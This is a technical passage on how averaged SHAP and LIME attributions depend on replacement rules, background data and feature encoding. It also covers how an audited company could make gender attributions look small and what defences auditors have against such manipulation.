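Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP with conditional replacement, and Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues are among the strongest defenders of that choice. Their main objection to independent replacement is that it uses impossible cases, which the model wasn't trained on. The model's outputs for those cases can be erratic, and independent replacement averages them into the explanations of its outputs for real people.

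They demonstrated this with 10,000 artificial records of 20 features each. In 99% of the records, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features gave readings of the opposite value. A model learned to detect the outliers with 100% accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest scores to the five features that break the pattern. With independent replacement, about a quarter of the explanations failed to do this at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Far fewer failed with conditional replacement.

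However, the researchers had created the data, so they could draw replacement values from the true distribution. Anyone working with real data has to estimate that distribution, and *RelShap* (2026) notes that estimation can introduce errors that independent replacement avoids. Miroshnikov and colleagues call exact conditional values infeasible with many features and say the error bounds of several common approximations are unknown. Two analysts who both report "conditional SHAP" can get different charts because they estimated the dependencies differently.

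Conditional replacement works best when the model is used only to study something else. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, which tends to select only one gene from a correlated group, and ranked the genes by mean absolute attribution. At every position in the list, the conditional ranking had found more of the 40 genes than the ranking from independent replacement, which gives a gene a score of zero if the lasso selected a correlated gene instead.

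The same spreading of credit can reveal a proxy. Chen and colleagues examined a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. They found that conditional replacement gave credit to body mass index even though the model did not use it. They suggest using this effect to detect models that depend on a sensitive feature through other columns.

But the scores then depend on which columns the analyst includes. If the analyst of model $f$ includes only the first feature, its conditional score is 0.5. Adding the second feature halves that score to 0.25, and adding a third copy that the model also ignores reduces it to about 0.17. Suppose the model also uses an unrelated feature with a score of 0.2. That feature ranks below the first when the analyst includes only one or two of the matching columns, and above it when the analyst includes all three.

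Miroshnikov and colleagues propose treating strongly dependent features as one group. If the two features in the example enter and leave together, SHAP never runs the model on (1,0) or (0,1), and the group scores 0.5 for $f$, $g$ and $h$ under either rule. They prove that the two rules give the same group scores whenever the groups are independent of one another. However, the chart no longer shows which feature inside the group the model uses.

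### Choosing between them

Suppose the first feature in the example is the applicant's sex and the second is the title on the form, Mr or Ms. Model $f$ uses sex and $g$ uses the title, and both reject every man. Independent replacement gives sex a score of 0.5 in $f$ and 0 in $g$. These scores correctly show an auditor whether each model uses the sex field, but the 0 would badly mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the model treats men and women alike. Conditional replacement gives both sex and title a score of 0.25 in both models. This would alert the second auditor, but the first could not tell from it which field each model uses.

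Chen and colleagues recommend independent replacement for explaining a particular model, which they think covers most uses, and conditional replacement for learning about the data. Miroshnikov and colleagues take much the same position. For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting the independent version by default and discussing the conditional one when features have a meaningful structural connection, as sex and title do. This seems sensible for debugging, but an audit should always report both versions.

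The choice of replacement can also change how features rank for one fixed model. In the 2019 paper on asymmetric Shapley values, Frye and colleagues explained another neural network trained on the census income data. With independent replacement, which can combine "husband" with "never married", marital status scored higher than the "relationship" column, which has values such as "husband". With conditional replacement, the two closely correlated features scored the same.

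They then computed a third version, always revealing age, sex, race and native country before features such as education and occupation, on the grounds that the first four can influence the others but not the other way round. Sex had a fairly small score in the conditional chart but the largest of all in this one, although the network was the same in all three versions. These signed averages divide up the model's accuracy, and sex accounted for roughly three percentage points of it.

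### What the background data change

Even when everyone agrees on independent replacement, the scores depend on the background. Consider a model that adds 0.01 to its output for each year of age. By the formula for linear models, a 40-year-old's age scores

$$0.01\times(40-30)=0.10$$

if the background has a mean age of 30, and

$$0.01\times(40-40)=0$$

if the mean age is 40. Neither score is a mistake. Her age raises her output by 0.10 compared with the first group and makes no difference compared with the second.

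The ranking of features can change too. Suppose the explained sample consists of two people, aged 30 and 50. Against a background with a mean age of 40, their attributions for age are −0.10 and +0.10, so the mean absolute attribution is 0.10. Against a background with a mean age of 20, the attributions are +0.10 and +0.30, so the mean is 0.20. Another feature with a mean absolute attribution of 0.15 against both backgrounds would rank above age in the first case and below it in the second.

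This can matter a lot for a sensitive feature. For example, a model might subtract 0.2 from every woman's output, and an analyst might explain its predictions for women only.

| Background data | Score for sex |
|---|---|
| Men only | −0.20 |
| Half women, half men | −0.10 |
| Women only | 0 |

The last row correctly compares women with women, but it is useless as evidence that the model ignores sex. An auditor investigating a gap between women and men would want the first row. Laberge and colleagues set up their audit this way, with one group as the explained sample and the other as the background.

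*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely have a neutral baseline, and that the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the attributions. In the age example, a baseline of zero compares a 40-year-old with a newborn and gives the 40-year-old a score of 0.40. Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a fault only if researchers do not say which baseline they used, or if they present the result as the only correct one.

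Reporting the background's mean is enough for a linear model, but not for others. Suppose a model outputs 1 for anyone over 40 and 0 for everyone else. If everyone in the background is 40, a 50-year-old's age gets a score of 1. If half are 20 and half are 60, the mean age is still 40, but the model outputs 1 for half the background, so the score falls to 0.5.

Saying "we used the training data" can be too vague as well. Laberge and colleagues found that when a background dataset has more than 100 rows, some of the SHAP software's methods randomly select 100 of them. If ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, the mean age of 100 random rows will usually fall within about three years of the true mean. In the age example, an error of up to three years can move a score of 0.10 to anywhere between 0.07 and 0.13. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) lists the choice of background rows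 as one of three sources of random variation, along with the sampling of feature groups and the training of the model.

### Encoding the same information differently

A dataset can record age in years or in ranges such as "under 50", and race in eight categories or two. Hwang and colleagues tested how much these choices affect SHAP, using 2018 data for Virginia from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. They used XGBoost models to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, in a dataset of 46,144 people, and whether they had public health insurance, in a dataset of 25,524. They ran two kinds of experiment, which are easy to confuse.

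In the first kind, they changed the encoding and trained a new model on the result. Dividing age into ranges in the income data moved its rank in individual explanations by as much as 20 places. Such a large shift was possible with only eight original features because each category of job, race and so on had its own column. Where age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. The more ranges they used, the higher age scored on average.

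They also reduced race to two categories, one group against everyone else. The average score for race fell in every version. When the group was Asian people, race was the top feature for fewer people than under the original encoding, but its average score among those people was higher.

The models in these experiments were different, so the experiments do not show that the same decisions produced different averages. A model given only whether someone is under 50 cannot distinguish a 20-year-old from a 45-year-old by age, so age may affect its decisions less. A lower bar for age could accurately describe the new model.

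In the second kind of experiment, Hwang and colleagues kept the original model and changed only the data they gave to SHAP. They divided age into 12 ranges of equal width and replaced one person's age with the median of its range. The score for age fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and its rank from first to fifth. In the insurance data, merging White and Black people into one category brought the average importance of race close to zero.

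This can happen without any change to the model. Hwang and colleagues imagine a lender with four applicants, aged 30, 40, 50 and 40. Suppose the model adds 0.01 to its output per year of age and the four also serve as the background, so the mean age is 40. The 30-year-old's age then has an attribution of −0.10, and the mean absolute attribution is 0.05. Replacing every age under 50 with the median of that group, 40, raises the mean age to 42.5. The youngest applicant's attribution shrinks by three-quarters, to −0.025, because her unusual age has been replaced with a typical one, and the mean absolute attribution falls to about 0.038.

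Changing a person's recorded age can also change the model's output for that person. To check for this, the researchers measured *fidelity*, the share of people whose scores still add up to the model's original yes-or-no decision. Fidelity was 98% for the merged racial categories in the insurance data. This is a weak check, since an explanation can move all the credit from race to other features without changing the decision its scores add up to.

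The paper is inconsistent about whether the model stayed fixed, which weakens the evidence for that case. According to its description of the set-up, the second kind of experiment used a model trained on the original data, but according to the later formal description, the model is always trained on the transformed feature. The single person's result is clear because it is stated in the caption that the model did not change. For the other results, readers have to rely on the description of the set-up.

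Even an encoding that loses no information can affect the chart. If race has four columns, each with a score of 0.03, all four rank below an income score of 0.10, but their sum of 0.12 ranks above it. Hwang and colleagues add the columns' scores for this reason.

### What to report with an average

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, which they offer as a suggestion rather than an established standard. It covers the model and the output explained, the definition of the features, the baseline, the replacement rule and the sampling, as well as tests of the scores' reliability. Because it is designed for explanations of single predictions, an average also needs a description of the explained sample and the formula that combines the scores. For an imaginary lender, the settings might look like this:

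| Setting | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Version 3 of the credit model; probability of repayment |
| Features and encoding | 14 features; age in years; race in four columns, added together for each applicant before taking absolute values |
| Explained sample | 1,000 applicants drawn at random from last year's applications |
| Background data | 1,000 training records drawn at random, with the file saved |
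| Replacement rule | Independent |
| Calculation | Exact method for trees, with the software version |
| Averaging formula | Mean absolute attribution |

When a method relies on sampling, analysts also need to report the number of samples and the random seed. For LIME, instead of the background and replacement rule, they need to report the settings that define its neighbourhood: how it draws altered copies, how many it draws, how it divides features into bins, and the width that determines the copies' weights. The seed and the software version matter mainly for reproducing the numbers, but readers need the other settings to understand them. For example, a score of zero for sex could mean that the model does not use that column, or only that the analyst compared women with women.

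Most readers of a chart could not draw that conclusion from a table of settings. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) therefore proposes that whoever provides an explanation add a card stating in plain language what people can and cannot conclude from it. For model $g$ with independent replacement, the provider should state that the model does not use the applicant's sex, and that the zero score for sex is not evidence that men and women receive the same decisions.

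## How an audited party can make the average misleading

A developer who averages explanations to debug a model wants to find its faults, but a bank whose model is being audited may hope that nobody finds any. If the chart shows that the model relies heavily on gender, the bank could lose permission to use it. The bank therefore benefits from a low score for gender, and it usually supplies both the model and the data that the auditor uses to calculate that score.

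### What the auditor has to take on trust

Laberge and colleagues describe an audit in which a company keeps its model and its data private. For a bank, it might go like this:

1. The auditor asks for the model's output for every applicant, separated by gender. The bank can agree to this, because the outputs reveal nothing else about the applicants and little about how the model works.
2. The auditor finds that women have an average output of 0.58 and men 0.70, a gap of −0.12.
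3. The bank replies that the gap does not prove that the model uses gender. Women and men in its data differ in occupation and working hours, which it considers acceptable grounds for a decision.
4. The auditor tests this reply with SHAP, using women as the explained sample and men as the background data. This requires full records, and for privacy reasons the two sides agree that the bank will send only some of them. The auditor can also submit any input to the model and read the output.
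5. If gender has a large negative average, the bank may not use the model. If the average is small, the bank can go on arguing that the gap has acceptable causes.

The bank can run SHAP on its own records before it sends any, so it may know what an honest sample would show.

In Hwang and colleagues' version, the company also prepares the data. The auditor receives a copy of the prepared data and can explain the prediction for any record in it, but cannot change how the company encoded the records.

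| What the auditor needs | What the bank controls | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Which version it provides and how that version behaves | Submit inputs and read outputs |
| Explained sample and background data | Which records it sends | Run SHAP on those records |
| Encoding | How it records age, race and so on | Read the processed values |

The calculation in step 4 keeps the signs of the attributions, which gives the auditor a useful check. SHAP compares each woman with each man, and by the efficiency property the attributions in each comparison sum to her prediction minus his. If $\Phi_i$ is the signed mean for feature $i$ over all these comparisons, then

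$$\sum_i \Phi_i = \text{women's mean prediction} - \text{men's mean prediction}$$

Suppose there are only two women, with outputs of 0.50 and 0.66, and two men, with outputs of 0.60 and 0.80. Subtracting each man's output from each woman's gives four differences: −0.10, −0.30, +0.06 and −0.14. Their average is −0.12, which equals the women's average output (0.58) minus the men's (0.70).

Suppose an honest calculation attributes −0.08 of this gap to gender, −0.03 to occupation and −0.01 to working hours. Gender then accounts for two-thirds of the gap, and the bank's defence looks weak.

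### What official guidance covers

Regulators have discussed the methods behind averaged explanations, but no official guidance from 2025 or 2026 appears to establish when an averaged explanation is good enough evidence for an audit.

In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) examine how financial regulators could deal with models that are hard to explain. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published the paper, but the views are the authors' own. They say that regulators and model validators are more concerned with how a model works overall, while customers want to know about their own cases. They suggest that SHAP can show bank supervisors which factors contributed most to applicants' credit scores in general, which is the kind of overall view an average is meant to give. But they warn that explanations can be inaccurate, may not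 hold for a wider population, and can look plausible while being misleading.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also summarize 2025 guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. Under that guidance, insurers might be allowed to use a complex model only if they also use tools such as Shapley values or LIME and the tools' limitations are recognized. Where the risks are high or the tools are inadequate, insurers could consider a simpler model. Auditors and supervisors should get more technical information than policyholders. These points don't cover how an auditor should interpret a low average for gender.

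Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) is more sceptical. In its white paper *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), written partly for experts working on how to apply the European Union's AI Act, it questions whether explanations calculated after a model has been built are secure and reliable enough for official assessments. The office is warning about these methods in general and does not give a rule for interpreting averages.

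### From a low score to a favourable verdict

An auditor who sees a low average for gender and clears the model is relying on five premises:

1. The model behaves under the auditor's queries as it does in use.
2. The explained sample and the background data represent the people the model makes decisions about.
3. The encoding preserves the information about gender.
4. A low average means that the model relies little on gender.
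5. Little direct reliance on gender means that the model does not use it unfairly.

The verdict depends on all five being true. If an auditor is 90% sure of each and the doubts are independent, the auditor can be only about 59% sure of all five. Any of them can also be false without anyone cheating, so a misleading average does not prove bad faith.

### The model under audit and the model in use

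A bank may retrain its model after the audit. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that some complex models update automatically as new data arrive, and that it is unclear which updates count as a change of model. The bank may also not know much about its own model. The same paper cites a British survey in which half of the respondents only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because outside companies had supplied the models.

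The unfairness can also occur after the model produces its output. Suppose the model's score does not depend on gender, but the bank approves men who score at least 0.6 and women who score at least 0.7. The model's attributions for gender are correctly zero, but a woman who scores 0.65 is refused a loan that a man with the same score would get.

Even when the auditor has the right model, LIME and SHAP test it partly on synthetic inputs, so the explanations can depend on behaviour that no real applicant encounters. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) controlled this behaviour, and the summaries then usually ranked a harmless feature first, although race or gender still largely determined the real decisions. They assumed a company that must let regulators or customers query its model and expects them to reject the model if they detect bias.

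Slack and colleagues counted how often each feature ranked first, second or third in the local explanations, much like the top-three frequency described earlier, rather than averaging the attributions. The two summaries can differ a great deal. If income scores 0.31 and gender 0.30 for every applicant, gender never ranks first, but its mean absolute attribution is 0.30. In their example SHAP explanation, race keeps part of its score after the manipulation, so an average might have looked more suspicious than the count.

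The results are also stronger for LIME than for SHAP. In the LIME tests, the manipulated models made the same decisions as the openly discriminatory ones on every held-out case. In the SHAP tests, the decisions agreed in 75% to 91% of cases, depending on the dataset, so the manipulation changed some decisions as well as the explanations.

### Which records the auditor receives

A bank can send an auditor unrepresentative records by accident. If it keeps complete files only for the people it approved, its sample will leave out every woman it turned down, including those the model treated worst.

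Even a random sample can miss a small group. Suppose the model treats 2% of women very badly, and the auditor explains the predictions for 100 women drawn at random from a large population. The chance that none of them belongs to that group is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. In that case, all 100 explanations could be correct and the auditor would still have no sign of the problem.

When Laberge and colleagues let the company choose which records the auditor received, the sensitive feature's average attribution shrank by a median of about 90% on two datasets and 50% on two others. This was a signed average that compared one group with another, as in the bank's audit, so the result applies directly to averaged explanations.

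A 90% reduction would change the bank's gender score from −0.08 to −0.008, which an auditor might well dismiss. A 50% reduction would leave it at −0.04, still a third of the gap. The median result on two of the four datasets would therefore weaken the case against the bank without removing it. The experiments covered 46 attempts, and the researchers acknowledge that luck can affect how well an attempt works. The main experiments concerned one sensitive feature at a time. All the experiments used independent replacement, so they do not show whether conditional SHAP scores would shrink as much.

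An auditor who reruns SHAP on the same records can detect that the bank misreported its results, but not that the records were a poor choice, because the same records give the same low score again.

### What the encoding hides

Analysts often have good reasons to simplify a feature. Hwang and colleagues point out that people who build models often merge small racial categories into one called "other" because each contains too few people. An auditor who receives only the merged category cannot calculate a separate average for any group inside it.

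Hwang and colleagues also tested cases where the company deliberately changed how it encoded age or race. The summaries then generally ranked that feature lower, and in one case the importance of race fell close to zero.

They measure a feature's importance by its average SHAP value and its average rank, and in some experiments they report the share of people for whom it ranks first. For deliberate changes, they mainly report average ranks, which average positions in a list rather than attributions. Suppose age scores 0.10 for everyone and ranks first. If three other features rise to 0.12, age falls to fourth place while its average attribution stays the same. A fall in rank is therefore weaker evidence that the summary has hidden a feature's effect than a fall in attribution would be. Their definition of the average SHAP value leaves unclear whether they took absolute values before averaging,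 and the earlier doubt about whether they kept the model fixed applies here too.

After the changes to age, the explanations still matched the model's original yes-or-no decisions for about 89% to 97% of people, depending on the dataset and the number of age ranges. An auditor who knew the original decisions could find some of the mismatches, but if there were only a few, a bank could attribute them to ordinary rounding.

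Hwang and colleagues argue that an auditor may regard selective sampling as manipulation and forbid it, whereas any analyst might legitimately group ages. This seems right, and it makes intent hard to prove. But the auditor can conclude, without proving intent, that a summary based on four age ranges is poor evidence about a model that uses exact ages.

### Low averages with large effects

Suppose now that the model, the records and the encoding are all sound, and that gender has a signed mean of −0.01 among women. At least three different situations could produce this result:

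| Effect of gender on women's scores | Signed mean | Mean absolute attribution |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 for every woman | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| −0.50 for 20 women in 1,000, and 0 for the rest | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| −0.11 for half the women, and +0.09 for the other half | −0.01 | 0.10 |

The mean absolute attribution reveals the third situation, in which positive and negative scores cancel. It does not distinguish the first two, although 20 women could lose their loans in the second. The same dilution hid the effect of career breaks, and an auditor who has only the averages cannot correct for it.

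Even a small penalty for every woman may do harm. Suppose a model subtracts 0.01 from every woman's output, and one woman in twenty ends up less than 0.01 below the cut-off for a loan. Without the penalty, all of those women would have been approved. Whether the model relies "little" on gender therefore depends on how many people are close to the cut-off, which neither average measures.

### Fairness without direct use

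The last premise can fail even if the model never reads gender. Laberge and colleagues illustrate this with two perfectly accurate models that produce unequal outcomes for the same two groups. The sensitive feature's average attribution is −1 in one model and 0 in the other. They call the model with the 0 average indirectly unfair because its unequal outcomes come from correlations in the data.

Their other example concerns a job that requires carrying heavy objects. The employer makes decisions based on height and muscle mass, which differ on average between men and women. Any model that predicts these decisions well will recommend men more often, even if it does not use sex. The employer can argue that it needs strong workers, and an auditor may accept this. But height seems less obviously necessary than strength, and a SHAP score for height cannot show whether the job requires it.

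The bank's occupation feature raises the same problem. If nearly all the midwives in the data are women, a model that lowers midwives' scores will mostly lower women's scores. Even if SHAP correctly attributes the lower scores to occupation, the auditor still has to decide whether midwives are less likely to repay and, if so, whether the bank may treat them differently for that reason.

A model's direct use of protected features is still worth measuring. Hwang and colleagues note that basing individual decisions on features such as age, gender or race may be illegal under the American doctrine of disparate treatment. A reliable low score for such a feature would help the bank answer an accusation of disparate treatment, but not an accusation that it discriminated indirectly, through occupation.

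Popoola and Sheppard (2026) take a stronger position in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, arguing that explanations calculated after training cannot certify that a decision process is fair, however good the method is, because fairness in this sense depends on causal assumptions that observed data cannot supply. For example, the bank's records may show that women more often work in low-paid occupations without showing whether discrimination put them there. The argument concerns only certification, so a high score for gender can still give an auditor good reason to investigate, even if a low one cannot prove that the model is fair.

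### The gap that remains

Suppose the bank's choices lead the auditor to a different division of the same gap:

| Feature | Honest result | Misleading result |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| Occupation | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| Working hours | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Total | −0.12 | −0.12 |

The average output for women is still 0.12 lower than for men, but gender now accounts for one-twelfth of that gap instead of two-thirds. This appears to support the bank's claim that occupation and working hours explain the difference, although only the attribution has changed. The auditor knows the size of the gap from the outputs for all applicants, without SHAP.

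The total also limits what the bank can report. If the bank changed only gender's score, to −0.01, the three scores would add up to −0.05, and the missing −0.07 would show that they did not account for the whole gap. The bank could instead send records in which the gap really was −0.05, so that the scores added up correctly. But the auditor could compare that figure with the gap of −0.12 among all applicants.

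This check tests only the total, so it does not show which of the two divisions is honest, since both add up to −0.12. It also assumes that the bank gave truthful outputs for all its applicants. The auditor still needs the bank to say why women receive lower scores and whether that reason justifies the difference.

A model can also use gender when men and women have equal average outputs. If gender lowered women's average output by 0.08 and occupation raised it by 0.08, the two effects would cancel. Popoola and Sheppard give a related example in which two loan applicants differ only in their protected group. The model counts debt more heavily against one applicant and income more strongly in favour of the other, but both are successful, so comparing outcomes would not reveal the difference.

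An auditor cannot check mean absolute attributions even against a known total. When women are compared with men, the absolute averages must add up to at least 0.12, because removing signs cannot reduce the size of a sum, but their total can be higher. For example, scores of 0.09 for gender, 0.10 for occupation and 0.06 for working hours add up to 0.25. If gender's score fell to 0.02, the total would be 0.18, and the auditor could not tell from either total that anything was wrong.

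The usual SHAP bar chart hides even more if all applicants are both the explained sample and the background data. An auditor given only that chart could not tell whether women score lower than men, higher, or the same.

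## How auditors can detect or resist manipulation

The bank in the last section could lower gender's average attribution through the model's outputs on synthetic inputs, through the records it sent, or through the encoding. A defence against one of these does not protect against the others. For example, an auditor who draws a random sample can still get a false average from a model that discriminates only on inputs that look real. Even a correct average can support a wrong conclusion, so an auditor also needs evidence that does not come from LIME or SHAP.

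### Catching a model that recognises synthetic inputs

Slack and colleagues' manipulated models contain a detector that predicts whether an input is real or synthetic. The model applies a discriminatory rule to inputs that look real and a harmless rule to the rest. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) introduces a test for this switch. The test works because a model with two rules will often treat a synthetic input differently from the real inputs most similar to it.

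These methods assume that the auditor can submit cases but sees only the final decision, without a probability, and that the company does not know when the audit takes place or which explanation method the auditor uses. The auditor also needs realistic records gathered independently of the company.

The auditor first submits the realistic records and notes the decisions. To score any further input, the auditor finds its nearest neighbours among those records and separates the ones that got the same decision as the input from the ones that got the opposite decision. The score is

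$$s=\frac{d_{\text{opposite}}}{d_{\text{same}}+d_{\text{opposite}}}$$

where each $d$ is a typical distance, such as the median, from the input to the neighbours in that group. A score near 1 means that the decision fits its surroundings, and a score near 0 means that it is out of place.

Suppose a model refuses loans to women. For one real woman, the refused neighbours are at a distance of 1 and the approved neighbours at a distance of 3. The model refuses her, so her score is 3/4. LIME then makes a slightly altered copy of her record, with neighbours at about the same distances. The detector classes the copy as synthetic, so the harmless rule approves it. The neighbours with the same decision as the copy are now the distant ones, so the copy's score is only 1/4.

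A single odd answer is weak evidence of manipulation, so the test compares many answers. Carmichael and Scheirer score real records held back from the first step and synthetic inputs made from those records. They then measure the gap between the two sets of scores as the difference in area under their cumulative curves. For scores between 0 and 1, this equals the average real score minus the average synthetic score. If the gap reaches a chosen threshold, the auditor concludes that the model is manipulated.

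The experiments used COMPAS, the German credit data, and Communities and Crime, which combines US census figures with crime rates. The models made decisions using simple rules based on race or gender. The manipulated versions used one or two harmless features to hide these rules, so some cells contain two results.

| Dataset | SHAP, unmanipulated | SHAP, manipulated | LIME, unmanipulated | LIME, manipulated |
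|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | −0.02 | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| German credit | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.00 | 0.13, 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.12, 0.12 |

With SHAP's synthetic inputs, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 catches every manipulated model without a false alarm, but with LIME's, the threshold has to be between 0.11 and 0.12. Carmichael and Scheirer worked out these ranges after seeing the results, whereas an auditor has to choose a threshold in advance. If an auditor had only the COMPAS results and set each threshold halfway between the unmanipulated model and the less obvious manipulated one, the SHAP threshold would be 0.09 and would catch the manipulation in both other datasets, while the LIME threshold would be about 0.2 and would miss it in both.

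LIME is harder to defend because its synthetic inputs are less realistic, and even a model that wasn't built to deceive auditors can produce odd outputs on unrealistic inputs. An auditor who lowers the threshold to allow for this risks accusing an honest company.

An auditor can also use the same scores to correct an explanation. The auditor discards synthetic inputs that score below a cut-off taken from the real records, generates replacements until there are enough, and runs LIME or SHAP on the resulting set. Carmichael and Scheirer measured how highly the explanations ranked the features that the model actually used. For LIME on COMPAS, using two harmless features to disguise the model cut this measure from 0.31 to 0.10, and the correction brought it back to 0.31. For SHAP on the German credit data, the disguise cut it from 0.24 to 0.12, and the correction raised it to 0.27. An auditor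 could average the corrected attributions in the usual way, although the experiments looked at single explanations and at how often each feature ranked in the top three.

The correction cannot distinguish deception from a genuine exception in a model's behaviour. If a model that was not built to deceive auditors rejects a rare group of applicants but approves similar applicants, the filter may discard the inputs that would reveal the rejections.

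The test needs fairly little data. It worked almost as well with 10% of the COMPAS records, and the detection measure stabilized with more than about 1,000 synthetic inputs. But realistic records may be hard to collect, and Carmichael and Scheirer advise auditors to send queries slowly to avoid making the company suspicious.

They did not test a company that uses the manipulation only some of the time. Suppose the COMPAS model with one harmless feature applied its harmless rule to only a random third of the synthetic SHAP inputs it would normally apply it to. Because the measure is a difference between averages, it would fall from 0.20 to about 0.05, below the threshold of 0.09. The disguise would also be weaker, but it might still change a ranking.

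The test also works only if the model applies its discriminatory rule to the auditor's real records. If the company recognises the auditor's account and applies the harmless rule to every query from it, the answers for real and synthetic records will match and the test will miss the manipulation.

### Explanations that are harder to fool

Another approach is to change the explanation method so that the detector has more trouble telling its inputs from real data. Baniecki and Biecek survey several such methods in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023). Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' version of SHAP takes replacement values from people who resemble the applicant. Shrotri and colleagues' version of LIME lets the user forbid impossible combinations, such as an unemployed applicant with two years at their present employer. Carmichael and Scheirer point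 out that this method requires discrete data and someone with expert knowledge to write the rules.

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler remedy, multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. They had noticed that the two methods fail at different points as the company's detector improves. They rated detectors by the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. Detectors scoring about 0.45 already partly fooled SHAP, but only a very accurate one fooled it completely. LIME withstood detectors scoring up to about 0.7, then failed quickly above 0.8.

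Chauhan and colleagues tested SHLIME only on COMPAS, where its accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, and then declined gradually. However, the detectors were built to fool LIME or SHAP separately. The researchers acknowledge that they did not build one to fool SHLIME, which combines the two, so the comparison with LIME and SHAP is not fair. They also did not test whether SHLIME explains ordinary models well.

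Chauhan and colleagues chose to multiply LIME and SHAP scores partly because they believed that SHAP values lie between 0 and 1, but SHAP values can be negative. If gender scores −0.3 with LIME and −0.2 with SHAP, the product is +0.06, the same as for scores of +0.3 and +0.2. A signed mean of such products therefore doesn't show whether gender raises or lowers the output.

Multiplying the SHAP and LIME scores also lets a company hide a feature by completely fooling only one of the two methods. Suppose race scores 0.30 with SHAP and 0 with LIME, while a harmless feature scores 0.05 and 0.20. The product is 0 for race and 0.01 for the harmless feature, so race ranks last. A plain average would rank race higher, at 0.15 against 0.125. The plain average could also fail with other numbers, but a single zero would not be enough to hide the feature.

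### Explaining recorded decisions without queries

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, avoid synthetic inputs altogether. Their method needs only a table of real cases and the outputs that the system gave them. It asks how much knowing one feature's value helps to predict the output, and fits a sum of one function per feature:

$$C(x)\approx F\Bigl(\sum_{j\in J} f_j(x_j)+G\Bigr)$$

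Here $C(x)$ is the recorded output and $J$ is the set of known features. The constant $G$ is the starting value when no features are known. For numerical outputs, $F$ leaves the sum unchanged, and for yes-or-no decisions it turns the sum into a probability. During fitting, the method hides features at random, so the functions $f_j$ must predict the output from the rest. The fitted value $f_j(x_j)$ is the importance of feature $j$ for case $x$.

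The earlier models $f$ and $g$ show what this measures. Both reject every man, but $f$ uses the sex field and $g$ uses the title, Mr or Ms. The outputs are 0 or 1, each 0.5 away from the average. Suppose the method hides each feature half the time and gives both features the same weight $a$. The part of the output it fails to predict is $1-2a$ when it knows both features and $1-a$ when it knows only one, which can happen in two ways. Minimising

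$$(1-2a)^2+2(1-a)^2$$

gives $a=2/3$, so sex and title each have an importance of about 0.33 in size, whichever field the model uses. An auditor would learn that decisions follow sex, but not whether the model reads the sex field. The result resembles SHAP with conditional replacement, which gave each feature 0.25, except that these importances do not add up to the difference from the average prediction.

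To test manipulation, Rawal and colleagues used the same three datasets and the same kind of disguised rules as Slack and colleagues. They ran ten experiments on five set-ups, each with one version aimed at LIME and one at SHAP. In all but one experiment, LIME and SHAP ranked the sensitive feature first in no more than 5% of explanations, and even in that one the harmless features came first more often than the sensitive one. Rule of Thumb ranked the sensitive feature first in more than 89% of explanations in every experiment, and in 100% of them in six experiments.

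This is a large difference, but the manipulation had little chance of working against Rule of Thumb, because it changes the model's outputs for synthetic inputs and Rule of Thumb uses only outputs for real ones. To distort its results, a company would have to tamper with the records, which the experiments did not test. Each model in the experiments was also a single rule about race or gender, which is easier to recover than a small penalty in a complicated credit model.

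Rule of Thumb can also miss features that affect the output only in combination, such as employment type and loan length in the earlier example of model B. A sum of separate functions cannot represent such an interaction, so both features get an importance of zero, although SHAP gives each a mean absolute attribution of 0.5.

Rule of Thumb needs no queries, so it can help when an auditor cannot submit cases. Auditors in this position often train a *mimic model* to reproduce the recorded outputs and then run SHAP on the mimic. The Markup, a news organisation, audited Amazon's product rankings by collecting listings from the website and training a mimic. Rawal and colleagues repeated the audit with five mimics, which predicted which of two products Amazon would rank higher with accuracies between 69% and 72%. SHAP gave all five the same top feature, whether the product was one of Amazon's own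 brands, but the order of the other features depended on the mimic. Amazon could therefore have disputed much of the feature ranking by proposing another mimic of similar accuracy.

Rule of Thumb ranked the same feature first and also gave a high score to whether Amazon itself sold the product, which the mimics had not shown to be important. Rawal and colleagues argue that this finding is harder to dispute because it needs no mimic. But their method still fits a simple model to the recorded outputs, so Amazon could question the shape of the functions or how often the method hides each feature.

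An auditor can also add information that the system never received, such as applicants' race, and see whether it helps predict the decisions. High importance for race would show that it is related to the decisions, but income or another feature could explain the relation.

Researchers have tested all the defences described so far against the manipulation that Slack and colleagues published in 2020. Carmichael and Scheirer, Chauhan and colleagues, and Rawal and colleagues all used attacks that were not adapted to the defence being tested. In 2023 Baniecki and Biecek wrote that researchers in this field had not explored attacks designed to get round a particular defence, although such attacks are well known in research on fooling a model's predictions. The results are therefore good evidence that the defences work against a company that copies the published method, but much weaker evidence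 that they work against one that has read about the defence.

### Who draws the sample

None of these methods helps if the company chooses the records. In Laberge and colleagues' audit, the auditor already has the outputs for all applicants and can compare them with the outputs in a supplied sample. This comparison catches a careless selection but can miss a careful one, because the model can give two people the same output for different reasons.

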